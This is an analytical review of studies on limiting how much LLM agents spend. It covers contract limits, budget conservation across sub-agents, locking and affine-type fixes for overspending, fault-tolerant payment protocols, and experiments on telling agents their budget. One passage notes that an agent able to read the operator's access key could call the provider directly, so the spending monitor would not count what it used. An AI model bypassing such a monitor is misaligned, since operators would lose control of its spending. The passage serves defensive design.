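| Rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Ye and Tan present this 90% reduction in tokens as evidence that contracts prevent runaway spending. But the token limit can't have produced it by stopping agents, because no agent reached the limit. The average run with a contract used only 7% of its 50,000 tokens, or about 3,500. The reported variance of 10.1 million over 70 runs means that the squared distances from the average add up to about 700 million. No run can therefore have been more than about 26,500 tokens above the average, so none used more than about 30,000.

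The saving must therefore have come from the other differences between the two conditions. The agents with contracts had half as many rounds, a call limit, and prompts that encouraged them to economise. They made half as many calls and used about a fifth as many tokens per call, roughly 770 instead of 3,800. Fewer rounds would explain some of both changes, because each extra round adds calls and makes the history longer. The experiment can't show how much the prompts contributed; that would take further runs with three rounds and no budget information.

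A few very long runs probably account for much of the difference. Without contracts, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the average, so some runs must have used far more than a typical one. This supports Ye and Tan's claim that contracts make costs more predictable. It also suggests that a simple limit on rounds might have produced most of the same effect.

The agents solved 42 of the 70 problems without contracts and 37 with them. Ye and Tan report that this difference of 7.1 percentage points isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). If contracts had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 13% of the time. Working back from the p-value, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 2, so the experiment is too small to rule out a substantial loss.

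Whether the token savings justify solving fewer problems depends on the price of tokens and the value of a solution. The runs without contracts used about 2.2 million more tokens in total and solved five more problems, or about 436,000 tokens for each extra solution. At $1 per million tokens, each extra solution would cost about 44 cents, which many operators would pay for working code.

The tasks were also very short. Coding agents in 2025 already used about a million tokens on a software issue, so the results are weak evidence of how a contract would affect an agent that works for hours.

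### Crisis messages and contract modes

In another experiment, a single agent wrote crisis communications for 24 urgent scenarios. The contract limited its rounds and set a target quality score of 0.80, so the agent could stop once its message was good enough. It used 23% fewer tokens with the contract than without one. Ye and Tan describe the quality as statistically equivalent, but they rely on another non-significant difference (p = 0.32), from only 24 scenarios.

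In one scenario, the agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract finished. So a limit can help an agent finish a task as well as cut the task short. But this is a single case, and any limit that made the agent submit its draft would have helped.

Ye and Tan also compared three contract modes on 50 logic puzzles. The modes differed in how much the model could reason before answering and how long it had.

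| Mode | Reasoning effort | Time limit | Average reasoning tokens | Timed out | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 0 | 26% | 70% |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 718 | 14% | 76% |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 1,519 | 10% | 86% |

Ye and Tan conclude that more reasoning produces more correct answers, but the longer time limit might explain the whole improvement from urgent to balanced mode. Balanced mode's solve rate was 16 points higher, and its timeout rate was 16 points lower. If a timeout counts as a failure, the model solved 35 of the 37 puzzles it finished in urgent mode and 43 of the 45 it finished in balanced mode, about 95% in each case. The puzzles that timed out in urgent mode were probably harder than average, so reasoning may have helped with those. Running the model without reasoning but with a 90-second limit would have helped to settle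 the question.

The modes' names are a poor guide to their cost. According to the documentation for Ye and Tan's software package, urgent mode uses 20% more tokens for speed, and economical mode uses 60% fewer. But in the experiment, urgent mode used no reasoning tokens, and balanced mode used 75% more tokens than urgent. An operator who wants to save money should measure the modes on typical tasks before choosing one.

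### Controls in existing agent frameworks

Ye and Tan compared the controls in eight agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Google's Agent Development Kit and OpenAI's Agents SDK. All eight can limit a task's rounds and duration, and all at least partly support token limits. Ye and Tan argue that none has cost budgets, deadlines, success criteria or a rule that keeps sub-agents within a shared budget.

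The gap between these frameworks and Agent Contracts is smaller than this suggests. All eight frameworks already have time limits, which differ little in practice from a deadline. Anthropic's agent software, which isn't on the list, has a dollar cap. An operator could also set the code-review experiment's three-round limit in any of the eight. A contract adds a standard for finished work and puts all the limits in one place, where a program can check them together.

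Existing controls do have a weakness in limiting spending. Khan tested five of these controls on an agent running in a retry loop on Claude Sonnet 4 with a cap of 2 cents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen limited the number of steps but not the price of each. The other two controls tracked spending but checked it only after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all thirty runs, whereas Khan's own program, which reserves the cost before each call, never did. The runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so thirty runs are little more informative than one. The cap was also so small that a single call could exceed it. With a cap of $5, one extra call of that size would hardly matter, but a step limit could still allow spending far above the cap. In a similar test with a cap of about half a cent, spending under a step limit reached 1,395% of the cap.

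In one of Khan's tests, Ye and Tan's package did better than they promise in their paper. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a cap of 2 cents, it allowed one call and refused the next before sending it, so the agent stayed under the cap. In another test, however, the part of the package that wraps the model's calls failed on every attempt, and Khan had to enforce the cap with separate code.

The package works with several frameworks, including LangGraph and Anthropic's, so an operator can add a contract to an existing agent. It can also limit individual tools, so an agent might have 20 tool calls in total but only five web searches.

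Khan points out that this protection works only if every call to the model goes through the package. An agent that can run its own code and read the operator's access key could call the provider directly, and the monitor would not count what it spent. Preventing this requires either a separate environment without the key or a cap on the provider's side.

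## Dividing one budget among many agents

A contract limits what one agent may use. When that agent hands parts of its task to sub-agents, each of them needs a budget too. All the agents working under a budget may together use no more than that budget, whether they work in turn or at the same time. Ye and Tan call this requirement conservation.

### The conservation rule and its proof

Nobody has to watch the total continuously to achieve this. It is enough that every agent obeys a local rule:

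own use + budgets given to sub-agents ≤ own budget

The rule applies to each resource separately, so spare tokens can't make up for missing dollars.

The proof is by induction, starting with the agents at the bottom of the tree. An agent with no sub-agents has only its own use, which the rule keeps within its budget. Now take an agent *A* whose sub-agents each stay within budget, counting everyone below them. Then

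total(*A*) = own(*A*) + Σ total(sub-agent) ≤ own(*A*) + Σ budget(sub-agent) ≤ budget(*A*)

The first inequality holds because each sub-agent's total is at most its budget, and the second is the rule itself. The same argument applies to each agent above *A*, up to the top.

This proof comes from the appendix of *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, which first shows that the proof fails under a weaker rule that limits only the sub-agents' budgets. Under that rule, an orchestrator with $10 could give all of it to a second level of agents, which could give all of it to a third. Every agent could still spend up to its own budget, so each level could spend $10, for a total of $30. Ye and Tan state their rule for orchestrators in this weaker form, although their general law limits total use.

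### A budget passed down three levels

Suppose an orchestrator has $10. It keeps $2 for its own work and gives $3 to a writer and $5 to a research lead. The research lead gives $2 to each of two searchers and keeps $1. The table tracks the research lead's $5.

| Event | Spent so far | Set aside for working searchers | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead spends $0.20 on planning and starts both searchers | $0.20 | $4.00 | $0.80 |
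| Searcher A finishes after using $0.80 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Searcher B fails after using $1.50 | $2.50 | $0.00 | $2.50 |
| The lead starts a replacement with $2.00 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| The replacement finishes after using $1.70 | $4.20 | $0.00 | $0.80 |
| The lead spends $0.50 on a summary | $4.70 | $0.00 | $0.30 |

Every row adds up to $5. The $1.50 that searcher B used still counts as spent, so a retry can't enlarge the budget. The lead could pay for the $1.70 replacement only because searcher A returned $1.20. Without that money, the lead would have had only $1.30.

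The lead returns its last 30 cents. If the writer uses $2.60 and the orchestrator $1.40, the whole task costs $8.70.

### Equal, proportional, negotiated and pooled budgets

The rule doesn't determine how much each sub-agent should get. Ye and Tan suggest first holding back a reserve of 10–15% for coordination and unexpected costs, and then dividing the rest in one of three ways:

- **Equal:** every agent gets the same amount, which suits tasks of unknown difficulty.
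- **Proportional:** each agent gets a share that matches the estimated difficulty of its part.
- **Negotiated:** agents request budgets, and a coordinator caps the requests so that nobody claims too much.

Any of these can be combined with pooling, in which finished agents return what they haven't used and others may draw on it.

Suppose three agents share 100,000 tokens, 10,000 of which are held in reserve, and turn out to need 20,000, 50,000 and 15,000. The total is enough, but an equal division gives each agent 30,000, so the second can't finish. A proportional division works if somebody guesses the proportions roughly right. An equal division can also work with pooling. If the agents run in the order given, the first returns 10,000 tokens, which together with the reserve gives the second the extra 20,000 it needs. But if the second agent runs first, it can draw only on the reserve and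 stops 10,000 tokens short, unless it can pause until the others have finished.

A shared budget with no limit per agent favours whichever agent asks first. Khan ran four sub-agents at once on a shared budget of 5 cents. They stayed within it, spending 4 cents, but one made eleven calls and another only two.

A language model could divide the budget itself. As evidence, Ye and Tan cite *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2025), in which Amayuelas and colleagues found that models could allocate resources effectively. A model that planned the whole allocation in advance managed simultaneous tasks better than one that directed the agents step by step. This is encouraging, but dividing a token budget proportionally requires forecasting how many tokens each task will use, which is harder than assigning tasks to workers.

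The structure of the code offers some clues to how difficult a coding task is. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection* uses fixed rules instead of a language model to choose between a single agent, one specialist, a team and a longer research process. The rules are based on factors such as how many files a change affects and how far its dependencies extend. The reported share of wrong choices was 8.2%, compared with 30.1% for keyword rules. The comparison reportedly used 150 tasks labelled by three people, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks, so the exact figures are doubtful. Choosing the right team also doesn't show how much of the budget each member should get.

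### Fifty research topics and one overrun

Ye and Tan tested conservation with a team of three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. They ran it on 50 topics in technology, science, business, health and society. The team could use at most 100,000 tokens per topic, with a share set for each agent, and the research agent could make at most six web searches. They also ran the same team without limits for comparison.

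Ye and Tan report no conservation violations in the 50 trials with limits. But the overrun mentioned earlier, in which an agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000, occurred in one of these trials.

Both statements are true. The program checked conservation when it handed out the budgets, which never added up to more than the total, while the overrun was in what an agent then used. The proof by induction requires that the budgets fit within the total and that each agent stay within its own budget, and the second condition failed in this trial.

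The team may still have stayed within 100,000 tokens if the other two agents used no more than 44,000 between them. If they had used the full 60,000 that may have been left for them, the total would have been 116,000. A 15% reserve would have covered 15,000 of the 16,000 excess tokens.

The absence of allocation violations is weak evidence that contracts control spending, because a program that adds three numbers before it starts an agent should get the sum right every time. The overrun is more useful to an operator because it shows how far a single agent can exceed its share.

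The experiment also used several language models to score the quality of the reports. Scores varied much less with limits (standard deviation 1.75) than without them (9.07). Most of that difference came from one report that was produced without limits and failed badly. When Ye and Tan left it out, the variance without limits was only 1.4 times the variance with them, and they put the probability of a real difference at 88.5%.

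### When sub-agents read the same balance

The research team's agents worked one after another, but agents that work at the same time and share a balance can overspend even if each checks it first. Khan's three sub-agents did this, spending 69 units against a shared cap of 60.

The fault lies in the gap between checking the balance and recording the cost. It is easy to miss in testing because it causes an overrun only when the calls together cost more than the cap. When Khan repeated the test with caps of 69 and 100 units, the same faulty program stayed within them.

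The usual fix is a lock, which lets only one sub-agent use the balance at a time. While it holds the lock, the sub-agent checks the balance and sets aside the estimated cost of its call. It then releases the lock, makes the call and returns any unused amount to the balance. This works only if the programmer remembers to use the lock everywhere the code uses the balance.

Khan's remedy makes the faulty program impossible to build. It uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) tracks which part of the code owns each value. Khan gives the budget an affine type, which means that the program can use each budget value at most once and can't copy it. To spend from a budget, the program gives up the old value and receives a new one with the remainder. To delegate, it gives up the old value and receives two smaller ones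 that add up to it, so an agent that has passed on part of its budget can no longer spend from the original.

Khan wrote three Rust versions of the shared-balance fault: one gave two sub-agents the same budget, one copied the budget, and one used the parent's budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three.

Khan then compared the faulty program with three sound designs, testing one of them at two caps. Each version ran 30 times with three sub-agents on Claude Haiku 4.5.

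| Version | Cap | Runs over the cap | Calls allowed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python counter without a lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 |
| Python counter with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 |
| Rust shared budget with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 |

The ordinary locked counter was as safe as the affine budget and did more work at the lower cap. Dividing 60 units three ways left each sub-agent with 20, too few for even one call, so the split budget stayed under its cap by refusing every call. The locked counter could have done even more work if another sub-agent had waited and tried again, because the first call returned 8 of the 31 units it had reserved, leaving a balance of 37, enough for a second call.

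The thirty runs were again nearly identical, so they are weak evidence of how often the fault occurs. They are still convincing evidence of the mechanism, because the outcome follows from simple arithmetic. The last version used a much shorter prompt, so its actual spending isn't comparable with the others'.

The affine type adds protection against a forgetful programmer. Khan acknowledges that it has no advantage for a single agent, where a four-line Python counter did equally well. Code with access to the function that creates budgets can still create a new one, and the compiler's protection doesn't cover agents running as separate programs. The type also requires Rust, and none of the frameworks in Khan's catalogue of overruns is written in that language. Most use Python, so their users will usually have to rely on a lock.

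### What reservation ties up

Both the lock and the affine budget depend on reserving enough for each call before it runs. With Khan's default estimate, the reservation is about four to six times the actual cost, and no other agent can use the excess until the call ends.

Suppose several agents share $1 and every call really costs 10 cents. The table shows how many calls the budget allows with each of Khan's estimates.

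| Estimate | Reserved per call | Added delay | Calls at the same time | Calls one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text length with a safety margin, average | 62.0 cents | Negligible | 1 | 4 |
| Text length with a safety margin, median | 25.1 cents | Negligible | 3 | 8 |
| Adaptive version, median | 21.1 cents | Negligible | 4 | 8 |
| Provider counts the tokens first | 11.0 cents | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds | 9 | 9 |

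With 62-cent reservations, the program refuses the fifth call while 60 cents remain. Leaving that amount unspent matters much less with a budget of $100. Some calls have very large reservations, which raise the default estimate's average far above its median, so the adaptive version improves a typical call only slightly.

Over-reserving also costs money when an operator pays in advance. Khan calculates that a service running 1,000 sessions a day, averaging 50 cents each, would have to commit $3,000 a day to cover $500 of actual use. Waiting for an exact count makes sense when money is tight or calls are expensive, but it would delay an agent that makes hundreds of short calls by several minutes.

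Reservation fails if a call can cost more than the program set aside. Hidden reasoning can cause this because the usual output setting may not limit it. Khan reports that hidden reasoning can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible text. An operator can cap it with the provider's own reasoning controls and reserve for that maximum. At $15 per million tokens, an allowance of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents to each reservation. But most calls won't use the full allowance, and on tasks with extended reasoning Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

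The accounts also depend on the provider reporting usage correctly. Khan found four reports of missing or wrong usage figures in one framework, and simulated what happens when a provider reports only part of what it bills. When it reported half, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their cap, and the average overspend across all sessions was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, by an average of 138%. Comparing the accounts with the real bill after every three calls reduced the 138% to 23%. But few operators can do this if their provider's billing data arrives a day late.

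### Checking the budgets before anything runs

If the whole plan is known in advance, a program can check the budgets before the first model call. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection*, from May 2026, does this for teams of coding agents. Its checker goes through the plan once, adds up the sub-agents' budgets at each point and rejects the plan if any total is too high. The computation needed grows in proportion to the number of agents and links between them.

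The paper's example has an orchestrator with three sub-agents.

| | Rounds | Tool calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Given to the sub-agents | 30 | 100 | 160,000 | 210 | 5 | 2 |
| Left for the orchestrator | 0 | 0 | 340,000 | 90 | 0 | 1 |

The sub-agents' budgets fit, but they leave no rounds or tool calls for the orchestrator, so the plan satisfies the full rule only if the orchestrator is ordinary software that uses neither. A parent's own use generally isn't known before it runs, so the designer has to set aside an allowance for it and the program has to enforce that allowance.

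Seconds also add up differently from money. If three agents work in parallel for 100 seconds, only 100 seconds elapse, but the checker would count 300. This overcounting is safe, but the checker may reject plans that would finish on time.

The guarantee on total use assumes that every tool call uses a known, fixed amount of the budget and that no agent exceeds its own budget. The second assumption is doubtful for tokens. The program that runs each sub-agent checks before every round whether a limit has been reached, but it doesn't estimate how much the next round will use. One long call could therefore cause the same kind of overrun as in Ye and Tan's experiment.

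The paper also considers resource use that varies at random. The budget then holds only on average, and a formula gives an upper bound on the chance of exceeding it by a given amount. For an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens and up to 50 rounds of at most 6,000 tokens each, the chance of using double the budget is below 1 in 60,000. But the chance of exceeding it by 10% could be as high as 89%, so small overruns may still be common.

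The practical evidence is thin. Each check during a run took less than a microsecond, and the system completed five simulated coding jobs, two of them with deliberate faults. The tests did not cover whether real agents on long tasks stay within the budgets the checker approved.

### Lost messages and divided networks

In the three-level example, the research lead knew that searcher B had stopped and how much it had spent. On a network, the lead might know only that B hadn't replied. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how this can lead to overspending even when everyone divided the budget correctly. An operator authorises two payments, and a coordinator gives one each to workers A and B.

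1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but no reply arrives.
3. The coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back A's unused payment and gives it to B.
4. B makes another payment.
5. A's original request, which was only delayed, goes through.

The workers have made three payments but had permission for only two. A longer wait makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because a request that failed and one whose reply is late look the same to the coordinator.

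Zhu and Wang's protocol, published in October 2026, keeps money charged against the budget until somebody can prove what happened to it. Every unit of the budget is in exactly one of six states: available, in transit to another agent, reserved, uncertain, spent or written off, so the six amounts always add up to the original budget.

Before a worker can send a payment request, its program marks the money as uncertain and saves this to permanent storage. The request then goes through a gateway, a component in front of the payment service that accepts each request at most once. The money stays uncertain, even after a timeout, until one of three things happens. A signed receipt moves the amount charged to "spent" and returns the rest. A signed proof that the gateway never accepted the request, and never will, returns the full amount. Otherwise, an administrator can write the money off permanently.

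In the example, the coordinator could tell the gateway to refuse any new request from A. If the gateway confirmed that it hadn't already accepted the payment, B could safely have the money. If it had, the money would stay charged and B would have to stop at one.

A network can also split into parts that can't communicate. Suppose one unassigned payment remains and A and B are in different parts. If each must be able to use it without asking the other, both may use it, because neither can tell whether the other already has. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this. The safe solution is to assign the payment to one of them before the split, though it may then sit unused while the other needs it. Khan's three-way split wasted its budget for much the same reason.

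Sub-agents may also share a helper, such as a reviewer that combines two agents' results. The reviewer can't add the two agents' reported balances, since both may refer to the same money. The protocol lets agents merge budgets only if it can show that the budgets don't overlap.

| | Check before execution, May 2026 | Fault-tolerant protocol, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | Tool calls have known costs, and agents keep to their own budgets | Every paid action goes through the gateway, which enforces a maximum charge and issues truthful receipts; saved records survive crashes |
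| Guarantee | A plan whose budgets don't fit never starts, and total use stays within the budget | Spent and uncertain amounts together never exceed the budget, despite crashes, network splits and lost, late or repeated messages |
| Evidence | A proof, speed measurements and simulated coding jobs | Proofs, automated searches of small models and tests with deliberate crashes |
| Cost | Changing the plan requires another check | Money may stay frozen or be lost for good |

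The protocol's tests are closer to the faults it is meant to handle. Zhu and Wang used model checking on a small version of the system and also crashed two cooperating programs at awkward moments. Spending stayed within the budget in every case they tried. They also planted faults, including a refund after a timeout, and the tests caught them. They did not test the protocol with live language models or in a working business, and they point out that testing particular cases doesn't prove every implementation correct.

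The strongest assumption is about the outside service. Many services can't prove that a request will never take effect. If a service issues receipts but can't rule out duplicates, an operator who never receives a receipt may have to write the money off. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the protocol keeps the internal accounts consistent but can't guarantee that they match what the agent spent. The guarantee also doesn't cover a provider that can charge more than the agreed maximum, which brings back the problem of hidden reasoning tokens.

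## What a cap costs, and whether telling the agent about it helps

A cap stops some work that would have succeeded. An operator can try to reduce this loss by telling the agent about the cap, so it can plan its work to fit.

### What advance knowledge can be worth

Computer scientists studied a simpler version of this problem long before language models. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance. Its settings depend on that time, so it may have no answer if someone stops it early. An interruptible algorithm doesn't require a running time in advance because it always has an answer ready and keeps improving it.

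Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, suggested building an interruptible algorithm from a contract algorithm by running the contract algorithm for 1 second, then starting again with 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. When interrupted, the new algorithm returns the result of the longest finished run.

The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run finishes, because the time has gone but the result isn't available yet.

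| Length of current run | Finishes at | Longest run finished before that | Time elapsed ÷ longest finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

In general, the run of length 2^*k* finishes at 1 + 2 + … + 2^*k* = 2^(*k*+1) − 1, and the run before it had length 2^(*k*−1). The ratio is

(2^(*k*+1) − 1) / 2^(*k*−1) = 4 − 1/2^(*k*−1)

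which approaches 4 but never reaches it. A system that doesn't know its deadline can therefore always do at least as well as one that knows it but has only a quarter of the time.

Doubling is the best growth rate. If each run is *c* times as long as the last, the ratio approaches *c*²/(*c* − 1). This exceeds 4 by (*c* − 2)²/(*c* − 1), which is zero only when *c* is 2. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no sequence of runs on one processor can beat a factor of four.

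Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) showed in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that the factor falls to about 2.6 with two processors and 1.9 with four. Extra processors help meet a deadline but don't lower the bill, since two processors running 2.6 times as long use 5.2 times as much computing.

Four is a worst case and assumes that every run starts from scratch. A coding agent that keeps its edits and notes loses less when someone stops it. A research agent that writes its report at the end is closer to a contract algorithm and has more to gain from knowing its limit. Later work, such as *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) and *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024), covers systems with an imperfect forecast of the deadline.

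The theory also assumes that a contract algorithm can fit its work to the time available. A language-model agent can do this only if it can roughly estimate what its work will cost.

### How much agents use, and how well they predict it

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults reported on GitHub. Each model attempted every issue four times.

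Of four runs on the same issue, the most expensive typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, though in extreme cases one run used up to 30 times as many tokens as another. A cap that one run stays well under may therefore stop the next run of the same task.

Spending more didn't reliably help. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each issue by cost, success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The more expensive runs involved far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. This doesn't show that a cap would have been harmless, because nobody set these costs in advance. An agent that gets into difficulty both spends more and fails more often, so some of the expensive successes may have needed all the tokens they used.

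The models were also slow to stop when they were failing. They generally used more tokens on the 100 issues that none of the eight solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2.

Bai and colleagues then asked each model to forecast its own token use. The agent could inspect the code and run the existing tests first, but could not attempt a repair. The strongest correlation between forecast and actual use, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, was 0.39, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation. All eight models usually forecast too little, especially for input tokens, which make up most of the bill.

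Forecasting also cost Sonnet 4 more than twice as much as the task itself, while for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much. The prompt included a worked example of a forecast. Without it, only two models could still follow the instructions, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. Experts' time estimates weren't much better as a guide to token use. Of the issues they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour.

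A forecast may improve once the work has started. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed finished runs to five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After each turn, the model had to give a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web research, software issues and simulated warehouse management.

All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, on all four kinds of task. Models that were better at the task weren't necessarily better at forecasting. Opus 4.7 solved the most software issues (71.9%), but its predicted ranges contained the true figure only 30.3% of the time, compared with 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant, which solved 57.8%.

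On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping each run at the first prediction of "impossible" would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but it would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't account for the tokens needed to ask for a forecast after every turn.

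An operator can also avoid forecasting the cost by doubling the cap after each failure. The first attempt gets $1, the next $2, then $4 and so on. The failed attempts together cost less than twice what the task needs, so the total stays below three times that amount even if every attempt starts from scratch. The operator needs a reliable check on the result, such as a test suite, and a point at which to give up, because some tasks will fail on any budget.

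### Budget Tracker

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether agents do better if they can see their budget. Its Budget Tracker adds a short note after each tool result, giving the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. The opening prompt also contains advice for each level of remaining budget. For example, the agent should try three to five varied searches at once when at least 70% is left, and make one tightly focused search when less than 30% is left.

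The main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. With a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.6% correctly without the tracker and 14.6% with it. Each figure averages three runs, with a reported spread of 1.2 points either way, so chance could explain part of the difference. But scores were also higher with the tracker for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and on two other sets of questions.

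Liu and colleagues also report that the tracker achieved similar accuracy with a tenth of the tool budget and cost 31.3% less. The last column of the table below divides the cost per question by the share answered correctly.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Calls allowed per tool | Correct | Searches used | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents | 50 cents |
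| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents | 76 cents |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents | 79 cents |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents | 53 cents |

The saving is real but smaller than the tenfold cut in the budget suggests, because the agent without the tracker averaged only 14 searches under a limit of 100. Much of the saving also comes from the lower limit rather than the tracker. With a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker was 2.5 points more accurate than the one without it and cost 31% more, and each correct answer cost about the same.

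A fuller system called BATS also keeps a written plan and checks each proposed answer. It then accepts the answer, continues or tries a new approach, depending on what it finds and how much budget remains. BATS answered 24.6% of the questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly twice as many as the ordinary agent, but it used about 87 searches and cost about $1.10 per question, eleven times as much. It still beat running the ordinary agent repeatedly on the same number of calls and taking the most common answer.

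The tracker's largest gain was on software tasks. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on the same 500 issues that Bai's group used, with a cap on total tool calls. At 50 calls, the model solved 36.8% of the issues without the tracker and 55.4% with it, at almost the same cost. Without the tracker, the model needed 60 calls to reach 53.2%, so the tracker helped about as much as ten extra calls.

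These runs also show how much harm a badly placed cap can do. Without the tracker, lowering the cap from 70 calls to 50 saved only 3 cents per issue, or 14%, but cut the share of issues solved from 63.0% to 36.8%. The agent had already spent most of the money by the time the lower cap stopped it.

### A trial with a placebo

Budget Tracker gives an agent advice and a longer prompt as well as its balance, and any change to a prompt can alter what a model does. Medical researchers control for a similar problem by giving the comparison group a placebo. In November 2026, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues used the same method with agents in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*

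In the main experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, tried to fix 136 short Python functions, each with a bug. On each turn the agent submitted a complete program and learned only how many hidden tests the program had passed. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The agent worked on every function four times under each of five conditions, for 544 runs per condition. With the supporting experiments, the study covers 5,835 runs.

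| Sentence added to the prompt | Cap enforced? | Solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| States the cap | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Irrelevant remark (placebo) | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| States the cap | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Telling agents about the cap didn't help. Their success rate was 2.8 percentage points lower than that of agents given an irrelevant remark of similar length, which said that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 0.7. With a tighter cap, the loss was 4.2 points. A running countdown of the remaining tokens did no better than a meaningless line inserted at the same places (58.0% and 58.7% of tasks solved), and three other wordings made little difference.

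Announcing the cap raised success by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing, a statistically significant difference. But the placebo, an irrelevant remark, raised it by 7.2 points. Without the placebo, Nabi and colleagues would have concluded that announcing the cap helps. Nobody knows whether the remark helped because it mentioned an evaluation or whether almost any extra sentence would have had the same effect. The trial used only one such remark, so it can't separate these explanations.

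When the prompt stated the cap but nothing enforced it, the agent used about six times the stated amount on average (second row of the table). This suggests that the stated cap had little influence on how much the agent used.

### The measured price of the cap

The silent cap reduced the tokens per solved task by a factor of almost 12 and the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points. The "uncapped" agents had a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and 136 of the 544 runs without any added sentence reached it. Those runs accounted for nearly all of that group's 144 failures and well over half of its tokens. Most of the saving therefore came from stopping runs that would have failed anyway.

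The twelvefold figure is an average, though, and an operator deciding whether to lift the cap needs to know what the additional solutions cost. The uncapped agents solved 400 tasks and the silently capped ones solved 291. The 109 additional solutions took about 5.1 million more tokens, or 47,000 each. At $1 per million tokens, that is about 5 cents per additional solution, which most operators would gladly pay.

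A somewhat looser cap might have kept most of the saving while letting the agent solve more tasks. On a separate set of 18 small programs, the agent solved 63.0% with a cap of about one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. In the main experiment, four attempts would have needed a cap of only 3,064 tokens, far below the 40,000 at which the hopeless runs stopped.

A cap can also prevent a weak model from succeeding at all. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 succeeded in 11.1% of its 36 runs without a cap and in none of its 108 runs with one.

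### Why the two studies may differ

Liu's group found that telling the agent about its budget helped, but Nabi's group found that it didn't. Their experiments differ in several ways, some of which explain the conflicting results better than others.

Task length seems to explain the difference in results better than the kind of work does. Budget Tracker's main test was on web search and the placebo trial was on code, but the tracker's largest gain was also on code. An agent with 50 tool calls can choose between exploring further and finishing a repair, while an agent with two attempts has almost nothing to plan.

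The agents in the placebo trial also had little need to save anything for the end. The program tested each attempt as soon as it arrived, except one that took the agent past the cap, so the agent could lose at most its latest attempt to a cutoff. In the older theory's terms, this work was nearly interruptible, so knowing the limit should help little. An agent repairing a large project, however, may have an almost complete solution when its calls run out. If Budget Tracker prompted agents to finish in time, that could explain the large gain at 50 calls.

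The unit a cap is measured in may matter too. An agent can count its remaining tool calls exactly, and each call uses one. But it can't predict how many tokens its next attempt will use, so even an accurate countdown of tokens is hard to act on. For this reason, Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their trial with a limit on rounds.

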